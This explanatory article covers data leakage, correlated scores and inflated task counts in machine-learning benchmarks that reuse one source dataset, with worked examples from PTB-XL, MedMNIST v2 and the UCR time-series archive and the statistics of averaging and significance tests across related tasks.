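# Data leakage and overlap in benchmarks that reuse one dataset for many tasks

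## How one dataset becomes many benchmark tasks

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of prediction problems, with data and scoring rules, that researchers use to compare models. Medical benchmarks often draw several problems from a single dataset, because few hospitals release patient data and labelling it takes clinical training. For example, the same ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, can test whether a model recognises an old heart attack in one task and an irregular rhythm in another.

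This reuse carries two risks. Four tasks may provide much less evidence than four independent tests would, because all four scores come from the same patients. Also, a patient whose data trained the model on one task may be in the test set for another, and the model may then score better than it would on new patients.

### Records, labels, splits and scores

A record is one item of data, such as an image, a slice of a scan or an ECG. Its subject is the person or animal it comes from. In clinical data the subject is a patient, and one patient can contribute many records. A label is a fact about the record that a model has to predict, such as that an ECG shows atrial fibrillation. In a multi-label dataset, one record can have several labels. For example, an ECG can show both an irregular heartbeat and signs of an old infarction. A task is one prediction problem defined on a dataset, with its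 own target and score. The target may be a single label or a group of labels.

A split divides the data into training, validation and test parts. The model learns from the training part, its developers use the validation part to choose between versions, and the final score on the test part estimates how well the model would do on new cases. Data leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model during training or selection, making that estimate inaccurate. Suppose a patient has two ECGs, one in the training part and one in the test part. The model can learn the peculiarities of that patient's heart from the first ECG and use them on the second, which it couldn't do with a new patient.

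Many current models have two parts: an encoder that turns the record into features (a list of numbers), and a small classifier that turns the features into a prediction. Developers usually pretrain the encoder, which means training it beforehand on a large separate dataset. *Position* (Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues, 2026) compared five ECG encoders pretrained on 800,035 recordings from 161,352 patients. Each encoder was frozen, and a separate logistic regression was trained on its features for every label. In fine-tuning, by contrast, the encoder keeps changing as it learns the new task. *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) took a model trained on one ECG dataset, replaced its top layer and continued training it on another. With 85 training recordings, the fine-tuned model scored about 10% lower than one trained on 64 times as many. Results like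 this make a shared encoder attractive, but sharing an encoder can also let data from one task affect the score on another.

The usual score in this field is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

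Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the model's scores for a random positive and a random negative record. For example, if a test set holds two ECGs with atrial fibrillation, scored 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it, scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six positive-negative pairs. The positive scored 0.9 ranks above all three negatives and the one scored 0.4 ranks above two, so the AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. Strodthoff and colleagues included a naive model that gives every ECG the same prediction, the label's frequency in the training data. Because all its pairs tie, its AUROC is exactly 0.500 on every task.

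For a task with many labels, researchers usually report macro-AUROC, the unweighted mean of the per-label AUROCs, so rare labels count as much as common ones. In one task that Berger and colleagues examined, one label has a single positive test ECG and another has 322.

### PTB-XL and its four usual tasks

PTB-XL is a public collection of ten-second ECGs, recorded from 1989 to 1996, from the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, Germany's national metrology institute. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes a first release of 21,837 recordings from 18,885 patients, and many papers still quote those figures. The page for release 1.0.3, published under the same title (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2022), lists 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients, after the maintainers removed 38 duplicate recordings. Counts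 below refer to release 1.0.3 unless noted.

Each recording has one or more of 71 standard statements. There are 44 diagnostic statements (what is wrong with the heart), 19 form statements (what the waveform looks like) and 12 rhythm statements. These add up to 75 rather than 71 because four statements, including long QT interval, are both diagnostic and form statements.

The 44 diagnostic statements also have a hierarchy. The label table in PhysioNet's *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset 1.0.3* groups them into 23 subclasses, and the subclasses into five superclasses: normal ECG, myocardial infarction (heart attack), conduction disturbance, hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) and ST/T change (a change in the part of the trace after the tall spike of each heartbeat). The text of the 2020 paper gives 24 subclasses, but its table lists 23.

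Researchers commonly report four tasks from this structure. Each one keeps only the recordings that have at least one label in its group, so the sizes differ. Berger and colleagues give these counts:

| Task | Labels | ECGs | An example label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superclass | 5 | 21,388 | Myocardial infarction |
| Subclass | 23 | 21,388 | Anterior myocardial infarction |
| Form | 19 | 8,978 | Q waves present |
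| Rhythm | 12 | 21,030 | Sinus rhythm |

Suppose a cardiologist marks an ECG with "anteroseptal myocardial infarction", "Q waves present" and "sinus rhythm". The first is one of six diagnostic statements in the anterior infarction subclass, which belongs to the myocardial infarction superclass. So this recording is a positive example in all four tasks.

The four tasks together have 72,784 entries, which come from fewer than 21,800 recordings. The superclass and subclass tasks use the same 21,388 ECGs. The superclass and rhythm tasks must share at least 20,619 ECGs, or 98% of the rhythm task, because their combined size exceeds that of the whole dataset by that number.

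The labels overlap too. "Normal ECG" appears unchanged in the superclass and subclass tasks, with the same 963 positive test recordings in each. "Non-specific ST changes" appears in both the subclass and form tasks, with the same 767 positives overall. These make up 3.6% of the subclass task and 8.5% of the form task, because the form task has far fewer negatives. The four tasks therefore have 59 labels in total, of which 57 are distinct. However, "ST/T change" is the name of both a superclass and a narrower subclass within it, so labels with the same name are not always identical.

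Even when two tasks use different labels, the labels for one can largely determine the labels for the other. An ECG belongs to a superclass exactly when it belongs to at least one of that superclass's subclasses. Strodthoff and colleagues trained a model on the 44 fine diagnostic statements, then added up its predicted probabilities within each group, capping each sum at one, to predict the coarser labels. Models trained directly on the coarse labels did about as well, and in some cases slightly worse. A good superclass score therefore adds little to what a good score on the finer labels already shows about a model.

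The number of tasks need not be four. Strodthoff and colleagues ran six label tasks, adding one with all 71 statements and one with the 44 diagnostic statements, and also predicted age, sex and signal quality from the same recordings. *Bridging Performance Gaps for ECG Foundation Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses four tasks, but with 71, 44, 23 and 12 labels, omitting the superclass and form tasks. Four of the "six ECG classification benchmarks" in *Reasoning Before Diagnosis* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) are PTB-XL tasks.

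### Other ways to divide a source

Besides using a label hierarchy, a designer can turn each label into its own yes-or-no task, so a dataset with 23 labels yields 23 tasks. Three-dimensional scans can be sliced from front to back for one set of images and from top to bottom for another, with both sets showing the same organs of the same people. Different channels of one recording can also serve as separate inputs. *Knowledge-enhanced Multimodal ECG Representation Learning with Arbitrary-Lead Inputs* (2025) reports scores for the same ECGs with anything from one to all twelve leads, which are the standard views of the heart that an ECG machine records. Health records can supply several prediction times, so that one task is to determine whether a patient has heart failure today and another is to predict whether the patient will have it within a year.

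### Why designers reuse data

Labeling a dataset takes a lot of expert work. For PTB-XL, up to two cardiologists annotated each recording, and a technical expert then reviewed the whole collection for noise and other defects. Even so, Wagner and colleagues could confirm that a human had checked the labels for only 73.7% of the first release. Because the dataset already has labels for 71 kinds of statement, a designer can add another task with almost no extra work, whereas a new dataset would have to be annotated from scratch.

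Access is the other bottleneck. Hospitals record ECGs routinely, but Berger and colleagues point out that privacy constraints and institutional rules keep most of them from being shared. PTB-XL stayed restricted for more than twenty years after its last recording. Researchers therefore rely heavily on the few open datasets. Of the 28 papers on pretrained ECG encoders that Berger and colleagues surveyed, 23 reported results on PTB-XL.

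Using the same patients for several targets also has a scientific benefit, because it lets researchers compare the targets directly. Scores depend heavily on who is in the test set. When Strodthoff and colleagues predicted sex from the ECG, one of their models reached an AUROC of 0.92 on all patients and 0.96 on the healthy ones alone. If two targets come from different hospitals, a gap between their scores may be due as much to differences between the patients as to differences between the targets.

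When comparisons share the same patients, patient differences cannot explain a change in how models rank. On the PTB-XL subclass task, for example, an encoder called KED scored 0.949 for left ventricular hypertrophy, while a rival, D-BETA, scored 0.862. On the same test recordings, D-BETA scored higher for inferior myocardial infarction, 0.897 to KED's 0.881, although that gap is small relative to the uncertainty. Patient differences are harder to rule out across all four tasks, because the form task leaves out more than half of the recordings.

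### Related results are different from leakage

Suppose the test patients in PTB-XL happen to be easier to diagnose than usual. The superclass and subclass scores both go up, because both tasks are tested on the same patients. No information has passed from the test data to the model, and each score is still a fair estimate for its own task. But because the scores are correlated, a reader would be wrong to treat them as independent confirmations of each other, or to treat their average as if it came from four separate groups of patients.

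Leakage occurs only if the same patient appears in both the training and test data. Within one task, this happens when a split assigns records individually and a patient's ECGs end up in both sets. In the first release of PTB-XL, for example, 2,127 patients had more than one ECG, and their 5,079 recordings made up 23% of the total.

A patient who is in the training set of one task and the test set of another causes cross-task leakage only if the tasks share a model. Suppose a designer splits the subclass and superclass tasks separately, and one patient falls into the training set of the first and the test set of the second. If each task has its own model, trained from scratch, the superclass model was not trained on this patient's data and its score is sound. If both tasks train a single encoder, the encoder has already been trained on the patient's ECG. It has also been trained on the answer,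 since a subclass label of anterior infarction implies a superclass label of infarction. A rhythm label would have revealed less about the diagnosis, but the encoder could still have fitted to that particular recording.

| Patient's place in task A | Patient's place in task B | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Test | Separate or shared | Related scores, no leakage |
| Training | Training | Separate or shared | No leakage |
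| Training | Test | Separate | No leakage |
| Training | Test | Shared, and trained on A | Cross-task leakage |

Closely related scores and patient overlap can occur separately. PTB-XL comes with a recommended split that keeps all of a patient's recordings on one side. A benchmark that uses this split for all four tasks has closely related scores, but no patient appears on both sides. Berger and colleagues also used CSN, a Chinese ECG collection, which they had to split by record because it came without patient identifiers. A single task on CSN can't make one dataset look like several independent results, but some patients could still be on both sides of the split.

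## Counting tasks and tracing them to their source data

The PTB-XL paper clearly shows that its four tasks come from one collection of ECGs. Shared origins are harder to spot in a benchmark with dozens of tasks, each under its own dataset name. Such a benchmark may have count inflation, meaning it reports more tasks or datasets than it has independent sources of evidence. Measuring this inflation requires tracing every task to the people, animals or samples that its data came from.

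### A counting procedure

The count takes four steps:

1. List every task, with its input, its target and the dataset it uses.
2. Trace each dataset to its original collection, meaning the study or hospital that first recorded the data. A download site is only a stop on the way.
3. Put all the tasks and named datasets cut from one original collection into one source family. A dataset that shares its origin with no other is a family of one.
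4. Report the numbers of tasks, named datasets, source families and distinct subjects side by side, counting each subject once however many tasks use their records.

For PTB-XL the result is four tasks, one named dataset, one source family and 18,869 patients.

Step 3 needs a rule for when two datasets have the same source, and the choice of rule can change the count a lot. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) collects 94 prediction tasks on biomedical tables and groups them in two ways. The narrow rule joins tasks that use the same or overlapping observations. It puts 32 tasks into nine groups, one of which has twelve tasks built from a single collection of human genotypes, and leaves 62 tasks on their own, for a total of 71 units. The wide rule joins tasks from the same project, curated collection or specialist repository, whether or not they share observations,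 and gives 42 units.

The wide rule joins eight gene-expression datasets, on leukaemia, glioma, prostate cancer and other conditions, because one curated collection distributes them all. Step 3 would keep them separate because they come from different studies. The wide rule is still useful for checking whether a result depends on one curator's choices. This one may, since the model RealTabPFNv2.5 ranks first when every task counts once, but TabICLv2 ranks first when each of the 42 units counts once. Neither rule counts general hosts such as PhysioNet as a source, which is sensible because those sites store data from unrelated studies.

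Dataset names don't reliably show which tasks share data. Among the 94 tasks, Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found that 87% of the complete records in "sick" also appear in "thyroid". In *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) released 147 datasets but counted 133 distinct problems, because some datasets are copies of others with only missing values filled in or lengths made equal. The same name can also refer to different data. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens in research on imbalanced data, where one class is much rarer than the other, as part of an audit of 1,756 dataset entries from published papers.

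*Actionwave* (Peng, Hobley and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 tasks on signals from bedside monitors, is a good example of step 4. It first reports three sources, 29,733 patients and 33,883 hospital episodes, counting each patient and episode once across all tasks. It then gives the largest number, 1,399,966 labelled stretches of signal. Comparing the figures shows how unevenly the sources contribute. The intensive-care source supplies 70% of the labelled stretches but only 29% of the patients, or about 115 stretches per patient. The emergency-department source supplies more than half of the patients and about 2% of the stretches.

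When a complete count is not possible, a plain warning helps. *MI-Hyper* (2026) uses 308 tasks on microscope images of tissue. Its 52 dataset entries include merged collections and subsets of others, and the supplement states that they do not represent 52 independent groups of patients. Of the 308 tasks, 223 come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection of tumour samples.

Another option is to remove some of the tasks. *MedSkill-E²* (2026) presents a benchmark of 331 tasks for medical AI agents, 218 of which the developers wrote or expanded. These 218 come from 31 source questions, and one group has 40 variants. The shorter version of the benchmark keeps one task for each pairing of a source question with a skill, which reduces the 218 to 41.

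### MedMNIST v2: 18 datasets from 15 image collections

*MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) shrinks biomedical images from many sources to a common small size, so that researchers can compare image classifiers without needing medical knowledge. The benchmark has 18 named datasets, 12 of 2D images and six of 3D images. Each has a single main task, so the first two numbers in the count are both 18.

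Four of the datasets come from the same 201 abdominal CT scans. OrganAMNIST, OrganCMNIST and OrganSMNIST contain axial (across the body), coronal (parallel to the front) and sagittal (parallel to the side) slices, while OrganMNIST3D contains the organs as whole volumes. Each uses 115 scans for training, 16 for validation and 70 for testing, and the task is always to identify which of eleven organs the image shows. Counting the four as one family leaves 15 image collections.

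Grouping by publication gives a count of 14 rather than 15, because OCTMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST both come from a dataset release by Kermany and colleagues. The first consists of retinal scans and the second of children's chest X-rays. They share no images, so unusually easy images in one test set would not affect scores on the other. 15 is therefore the better count for judging how much independent patient evidence there is. The publication count could matter if the concern is labeling habits shared across one team's datasets.

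The inflation was proportionally larger in the first version of the benchmark. Yang, Shi and Ni (2020) offered ten datasets in *MedMNIST Classification Decathlon*, but the three Organ datasets were slices from the same image collection, so the ten datasets came from eight collections. They encouraged users to average scores over all ten datasets.

The number of distinct subjects varies far more than the number of images suggests:

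| Dataset | Items | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| ChestMNIST | 112,120 X-rays | 30,805 patients |
| TissueMNIST | 236,386 kidney cells | 3 tissue specimens |
| OrganA, OrganC and OrganS | 107,731 slices | 201 CT scans |
| OrganMNIST3D | 1,743 volumes | The same 201 CT scans |
| AdrenalMNIST3D | 1,584 adrenal glands | 792 patients |
| VesselMNIST3D | 1,909 vessel segments | 103 models of brain vessels |
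| SynapseMNIST3D | 1,759 synapses | 1 neuron in 1 rat |

TissueMNIST is the largest dataset in the benchmark and supplies a third of its 2D images, all from three specimens and so from at most three people. Its 47,280 test cells are enough to estimate very precisely how well a model classifies cells from those specimens, but they are almost no help in estimating how the score would vary from person to person. SynapseMNIST3D is more extreme, because all its training and test images come from one cell. Yang and colleagues give no patient numbers for several other datasets, including OCTMNIST and BloodMNIST, so the patient count stays incomplete unless someone checks the original releases.

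### The UCR archive: how the audit worked

The most thorough tracing of this kind covers the UCR archive, a collection of time series named after the University of California, Riverside. A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a heartbeat or a day's electricity use. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes the archive's growth from 16 datasets in 2002 to 128 in 2018, by which time at least a thousand papers had used it. The curators replied "mea culpa" to the criticism that the origins of the data were poorly documented. The archive had begun as a small project for one laboratory, and nobody had expected it to become a standard.

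In November 2026 Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, published an audit of all 128 datasets. They followed each dataset through the study that produced the data, the construction of the labelled task and the division into training and test parts, filling in two fields at each stage:

| Field | What the auditors recorded |
|---|---|
| Source publication | The paper, thesis, competition or data release behind the series |
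| Original task | A real task that someone outside the study needed, a toy task, or none |
| Data origin | Measured over time, ordered in some other way (such as by wavelength), or synthetic |
| Label origin | The source's own target, a recording detail, the identity of the subject or device, or a target the archive defined |
| Split provenance | Who divided the data, and by what rule |
| Split leakage | Whether the test part is independent of the training part |

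AI agents did most of the reading. One agent followed the links for each dataset, read the source publication and drafted the entry. It had to quote the sentence that supported each important claim and was not allowed to fill gaps from memory. A second agent read all the references before it saw the draft, then checked the claims and repeated the search for duplicates. Two more agents, running Claude Opus and GPT Astra, worked out every verdict again from the records, and another reconciled their answers. The human authors decided each case where the agents disagreed or the reconciling agent had low confidence, and reread the sources for contested datasets.

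The protocol didn't require a person to review a mistake if all the agents made it confidently. However, every entry is public and has a tag that distinguishes source text, computed results and inferences, so an outsider can check a verdict without repeating the whole audit.

### Pigs, gestures and artificial tasks

Three of the datasets come from one experiment on 52 pigs. The original researchers recorded pressures in each animal before and during induced bleeding, to see whether the recordings could reveal a haemorrhage. The archive splits these data into PigAirwayPressure, PigArtPressure and PigCVP, one for each kind of pressure, and changes the task to identifying which pig a recording came from. A model can therefore get a perfect score on all three without being able to detect bleeding. The training set also contains earlier pieces of each pig's recordings and the test set contains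 later pieces of the same recordings, so a model may be recognising that day's recording conditions along with the pig.

The archive also splits some gesture data from three-axis motion sensors into one dataset per axis. AllGestureWiimote and Cricket each appear as separate X, Y and Z datasets, and UWaveGestureLibrary appears as X, Y, Z and "All". These ten datasets come from three collections of gestures. *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018) describes the archive's counterpart for series with several channels, which includes UWaveGestureLibrary as a single dataset with three coordinates.

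Altogether, Swelam and colleagues judged that 52 of the 128 datasets have no real prediction problem behind them. (It is a coincidence that this is also the number of pigs.) They found four ways in which this happens, and five datasets fall under two of them:

- In 17 datasets, someone simulated or staged the data to demonstrate a method. For GunPoint, two actors at Riverside either drew a gun or pointed a finger.
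- In 14, the label is the identity of whoever or whatever produced the series, as with the pigs.
- In 13, the label is a recording detail. ECGFiveDays asks on which of two dates one person's heartbeat was recorded.
- In 13, the archive defined a new target. HouseTwenty asks whether a series shows a whole house's electricity use or the sum of two appliances.

The figure of 52 includes useful tasks that differ from the ones the data were collected for. AllGestureWiimote, for example, is on the list because the original study collected the gestures to identify users, while the archive's task is to recognize which gesture a person made. Gesture recognition is a reasonable task, and the pig datasets are a much clearer failure. Swelam and colleagues themselves note that a derived label does not make a task invalid.

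Of the other 76 datasets, only 38 contain measurements over time. The rest contain data ordered in some other way, such as the outline of a leaf or the spectrum of a meat sample, so they are weak evidence of how well a model handles measurements over time.

### What the audit found about the splits

Swelam and colleagues rated 41 datasets "Concern". In 17, at least one test series is identical to a training series. In the other 24, they found no exact copies, but the training and test sets share a source, such as a person or a recording session, that should appear in only one of them.

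The effect of duplicates varies by dataset. In PowerCons, 67 of the 180 test series also occur in the training part. In Worms, 10 of the 77 do, and a fast classifier called MiniRocket labelled all ten correctly but had an accuracy of 0.701 on the other 67. The copies raise its accuracy on the full test set by about four percentage points, to about 0.74. In nine of the 17 datasets, copies make up less than 1% of the test series, and FreezerRegularTrain has only one among 2,850. Duplicates can also lower a score. ElectricDevices has identical series with conflicting labels, and MiniRocket got only 36.5% of the repeated cases right, against 75.2% of the others.

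Cases that share a source can be a more serious problem than a few duplicates. The Wafer dataset has traces from six sensors for each silicon wafer, and the archive treats them as separate cases. The auditors matched the cases to the raw files and found that every training case has another trace from the same wafer in the test set. The heartbeats in ECG200 all come from one recording of one patient. ECG5000, ECGFiveDays and TwoLeadECG also come from one person each, so none of these four datasets can show how well a model works on people it wasn't trained on.

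The auditors rated another 65 datasets "Unclear" because the information needed to check the split is missing. For example, the Meat dataset contains two measurements of each of 60 samples, but no document shows whether both measurements of a sample went into the same part of the split. Of the remaining 22 datasets, seven have properly separated sources, seven have training and test periods from the same continuing process (such as different days of traffic on one road), and eight are synthetic datasets that the auditors did not assess in this way.

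Swelam and colleagues combine the first two verdicts and report that 106 of the 128 datasets, or 83%, either have a concern or can't be checked. The audit supports leakage concerns in only 41 datasets, some of them trivial in size, so it would be wrong to quote 83% as the share with leakage. The true number could be anywhere from 41 to 106, depending on what the missing records would show. The 65 unclear cases may be the more useful finding for a benchmark designer, since releasing an identifier for each subject or sample could have prevented them.

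### When a second task adds evidence

Reusing a source can still be worthwhile. *DaX* (2026), for example, draws 161 tasks from 44 datasets of tissue images and 28,182 patients, partly so that researchers can compare models on clinically different kinds of task. Different views of the same patients can also test different abilities. Yang and colleagues trained a standard image network on slices in each direction and tested it on the organs in OrganMNIST3D. It identified 91.6% of them from axial slices but only 70.1% from sagittal ones, a gap that a benchmark with only axial slices would not have shown. Both versions were trained on the same 972 volumes and tested on the same scans, so neither the patients nor the amount of training data can explain the difference.

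One way to check whether a second task helps to choose between models is to see if it changes their ranking. Here are the accuracies that Yang and colleagues report for seven methods on the three Organ slice datasets and on PneumoniaMNIST, which comes from different patients. The ResNets are image networks, with the image width in pixels in brackets. The other three methods are tools that choose a model automatically.

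| Method | OrganA | OrganC | OrganS | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (224) | 0.951 | 0.920 | 0.778 | 0.864 |
| ResNet-50 (224) | 0.947 | 0.911 | 0.785 | 0.884 |
| ResNet-18 (28) | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.782 | 0.854 |
| ResNet-50 (28) | 0.935 | 0.905 | 0.770 | 0.854 |
| AutoKeras | 0.905 | 0.879 | 0.813 | 0.878 |
| Google AutoML Vision | 0.886 | 0.877 | 0.749 | 0.946 |
| auto-sklearn | 0.762 | 0.829 | 0.672 | 0.855 |

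OrganC ranks the methods in the same order as OrganA, apart from breaking one tie, so it adds very little to the OrganA results for someone choosing a method. OrganS adds more, because AutoKeras moves from fifth place to first. The size of that move depends on the score used, since by AUROC AutoKeras ties with one ResNet at 0.974, just behind the leader at 0.975. Google's tool comes sixth on all three Organ datasets, which are drawn from the same scans, but first on PneumoniaMNIST, which is drawn from different patients.

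The labels alone sometimes show whether two tasks are distinct, before anyone trains a model. A task whose labels follow from another task's labels mostly repeats that task, as with the superclasses and subclasses in PTB-XL. An extreme case in the UCR archive is three datasets of muscle signals from the same five people, labelled by type of grip, sex and identity. The same five people appear in both the training and test parts, so a model that can identify them can also give their sex. Identity doesn't determine the type of grip, so the grip task tests a different ability.

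Tasks can also share their labels and differ only in the input. Three of the tasks that Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues collected use the same pairs of biological sequences, the same labels and the same split, but encode the sequences as numbers in three different ways. Comparing the three gives good evidence about the encodings, but no further evidence about whether a model can handle new sequences.

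The same limit applies to every task built from one source. Three labels for five people may show which properties a model can read from their muscles, but a claim about people in general still depends on five people. Fixing that requires new subjects rather than more labels. PathMNIST, one of the MedMNIST v2 datasets, has a single task of sorting bowel tissue into nine types, and its 7,180 test images come from a different clinical centre from the training images. That one task is better evidence of whether a model will work in another hospital than any number of extra labels on the original slides.

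## Averaging and testing results from related tasks

Benchmarks usually summarise a model by its average score over all tasks, and many papers then test whether one model beats another across those tasks. Treating tasks built from the same patients as independent makes both results seem more certain than they are. The size of this error depends on how strongly the task results are correlated.

### The effective number of tasks

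Suppose a benchmark measures a model on $k$ tasks. Each score has some error, because the test patients are only a sample. Let every error have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and let the errors on any two tasks have correlation $r$, so that their covariance is $r\sigma^2$. The variance of the average is the sum of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, divided by $k^2$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,[1 + (k-1)r]$$

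An average over $n$ independent tasks has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of tasks:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Four tasks with $r = 0.8$ count as 4/3.4, or about 1.2 independent tasks. With $r = 0.3$, they count as 4/1.9, or about 2.1. Adding more tasks from the same source soon adds little, because $k_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/r$. At $r = 0.8$, even a hundred tasks count as less than 1.25 independent tasks.

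This can change the outcome of a comparison. Suppose one model beats another by an average of 0.012 AUROC over four tasks, and the difference on each task has a standard error of 0.010. If the tasks are independent, the average has a standard error of 0.005, so the gap is 2.4 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 1.96. With $r = 0.8$, the standard error is 0.0092 and the gap is 1.3 standard errors.

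Real tasks rarely have equal variances. PTB-XL's form task, for instance, has fewer than half as many ECGs as the superclass task, so its scores are probably noisier. The exact variance of the average is the sum of all entries in the covariance matrix divided by $k^2$. The simple formula, which assumes equal variances, is still good enough for planning a benchmark.

### What the correlation measures

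Here $r$ is the correlation between errors. For a comparison of two models, the relevant errors are those in the difference between their scores. An easy set of test patients raises both models' scores, and much of that effect cancels in the difference, so $r$ for differences may not match $r$ for raw scores.

A researcher can estimate $r$ by resampling the test set's patients with replacement 1,000 times and computing the difference between the models' scores on every task each time. The estimate of $r$ for a pair of tasks is the correlation between their 1,000 differences.

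This estimate applies to new patients from the same source. Supporting a claim that a method will do better on new datasets requires a different $r$, the correlation between the method's advantages on two tasks from the same source family. This $r$ is the share of the variance in the method's advantages that lies between families, and estimating it requires a benchmark with many families.

The correlation between two tasks' scores across many models differs from both of these quantities. It is easier to compute and can be high even when the tasks share no data. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight language models on 54 benchmarks for AI agents. They picked 12 of the benchmarks, and each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12, mainly because stronger models tend to do better on most of the benchmarks. *BenchScope*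 (2026) recommends checking such correlations before reporting several scores, because success on six benchmarks means little if four of them repeat the same result. That is sensible advice for choosing benchmarks, but these correlations shouldn't go into the formula for $k_{\text{eff}}$.

### One source can dominate an average

Relatedness also affects how much weight a data source gets in an average. The three Organ datasets in MedMNIST v2 come from the same CT scans, but their combined weight is 3/12 in an average over the 12 2D datasets. If every source family counted equally, it would be 1/10.

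How related datasets are averaged can change the ranking of methods. An example uses the accuracies quoted earlier for seven methods on the three Organ datasets and PneumoniaMNIST. If each dataset counts once, Google AutoML Vision averages 0.865 and comes sixth, while ResNet-50 on 224-pixel images leads with 0.882. If the three Organ scores are first averaged and counted as one, Google's tool leads with 0.892 and ResNet-50 comes second with 0.883. This example is extreme because PneumoniaMNIST, a single chest X-ray dataset, then carries half the weight, and it doesn't show that Google's tool is better.

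The effect was milder in the larger benchmark by Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues. When each of their 42 wide groups counted once, a different model came first, but four of the top five models stayed in the top five, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.867. They also found no significant difference between any two of the ten models with the best average ranks, so the change of leader matters little.

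### Sign tests and rank tests

Suppose a hypothetical new method beats an old one on 10 of the 12 2D datasets in MedMNIST v2. A one-sided sign test gives the probability of at least that many wins if each dataset were a fair coin toss:

$$p = \frac{66 + 12 + 1}{2^{12}} = 0.019$$

Now suppose that three of the wins are on the Organ datasets. Merging them into one win leaves 8 wins in 10:

$$p = \frac{45 + 10 + 1}{2^{10}} = 0.055$$

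The result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level, although no score has changed.

The smaller p-value is too low if the three Organ results tend to agree. If they always agreed, a method no better than the old one would win on 10 or more datasets 4.5% of the time, more than twice the 1.9% the test gives. But merging the Organ results doesn't always raise the p-value. If one of the two losses had been on an Organ dataset and the method still won on the Organ average, the count would be 9 wins in 10 and $p$ would be 0.011.

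Rank tests have the same problem. Many researchers follow the guide to these tests in Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006). Some had been running t-tests on the results of cross-validation, which repeatedly divides one dataset into training and test parts. *Time for a change* (2016) explains that those results are not independent, so the t-test finds false differences much more often than it should. Demšar instead used one result per dataset and treated the number of datasets as the sample size, reasoning that different datasets give "a sample of independent measurements". But if two datasets share patients, their results are not independent either.

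For two methods, Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which ranks the datasets by the size of the gap between the methods and adds up the ranks of each method's wins. For more than two, he recommended the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each dataset and compares their average ranks. With $N$ datasets, $m$ methods and average ranks $R_j$, its statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{m(m+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{m(m+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

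Both tests calculate how often a result would occur if the methods were equally good and chance decided the outcome separately on each dataset. *Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success* (2018) lists independent datasets among the Friedman test's assumptions. Violating this assumption can inflate the test statistic. For example, entering every dataset twice leaves the average ranks unchanged but doubles $N$, which doubles the statistic.

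Demšar's worked example compares four versions of a decision-tree method on 14 datasets. The test statistic is 9.28, and a standard correction changes it to 3.69, above the significance threshold of 2.85. If the 14 had been seven datasets each entered twice, the correct statistic would have been 4.64 and the corrected value 1.70, below the threshold of 3.16 for seven datasets.

Adding tasks does help detect differences between models when the tasks are independent. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for a technique that measures brain activity with near-infrared light, compares ten models on 22 tasks that its developers treat as independent. A median of 2 of the 45 pairs of models differed significantly on random sets of five tasks, compared with 15 pairs on all 22. A designer who expanded five tasks to 22 by relabelling the same subjects could get a similar rise without new evidence.

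*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) also argues that extra tasks do not stabilise a ranking if they share their data. However, it goes too far in suggesting that independent tasks would give the same ranking whichever subset a researcher chose. The models' ranking on five of the tasks in *fNIRSAtlas* correlated at only 0.78 with the full ranking. Small samples vary even when they are independent, so an unstable ranking does not by itself show that tasks are related.

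### Evidence from SMOTE methods

Intharah and colleagues have some of the best evidence on whether results from the same source are correlated. They reviewed papers on SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of a rare class by placing them between real ones. Researchers in this field often make several datasets from one source by choosing different classes to be the rare one. The review's 1,756 dataset entries cover 775 distinct datasets, which come from 491 source families. Half of all uses of a family involve 41 of the 491.

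Some datasets in a family overlap heavily. For example, two versions of a yeast dataset have the same 51 rare-class examples and differ only in what those examples are compared with.

Eleven papers compared a new method with plain SMOTE on several datasets from the same source, giving 282 comparisons. Intharah and colleagues found that the margins clustered by family (datasets from the same source), but the wins did not. They ranked the margins within each paper and scaled the ranks from 0 to 1. The ranks of two datasets from the same family differed by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.34 when the family labels were shuffled (p = 0.002). They call this test exploratory because they had not fixed the hypothesis before seeing the results.

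This suggests that shared sources are a bigger concern for the Wilcoxon test, which uses the size of each gap, than for the sign test, which uses only wins. It doesn't prove that wins are independent, since 282 comparisons from eleven papers might be too few to detect a weak pattern.

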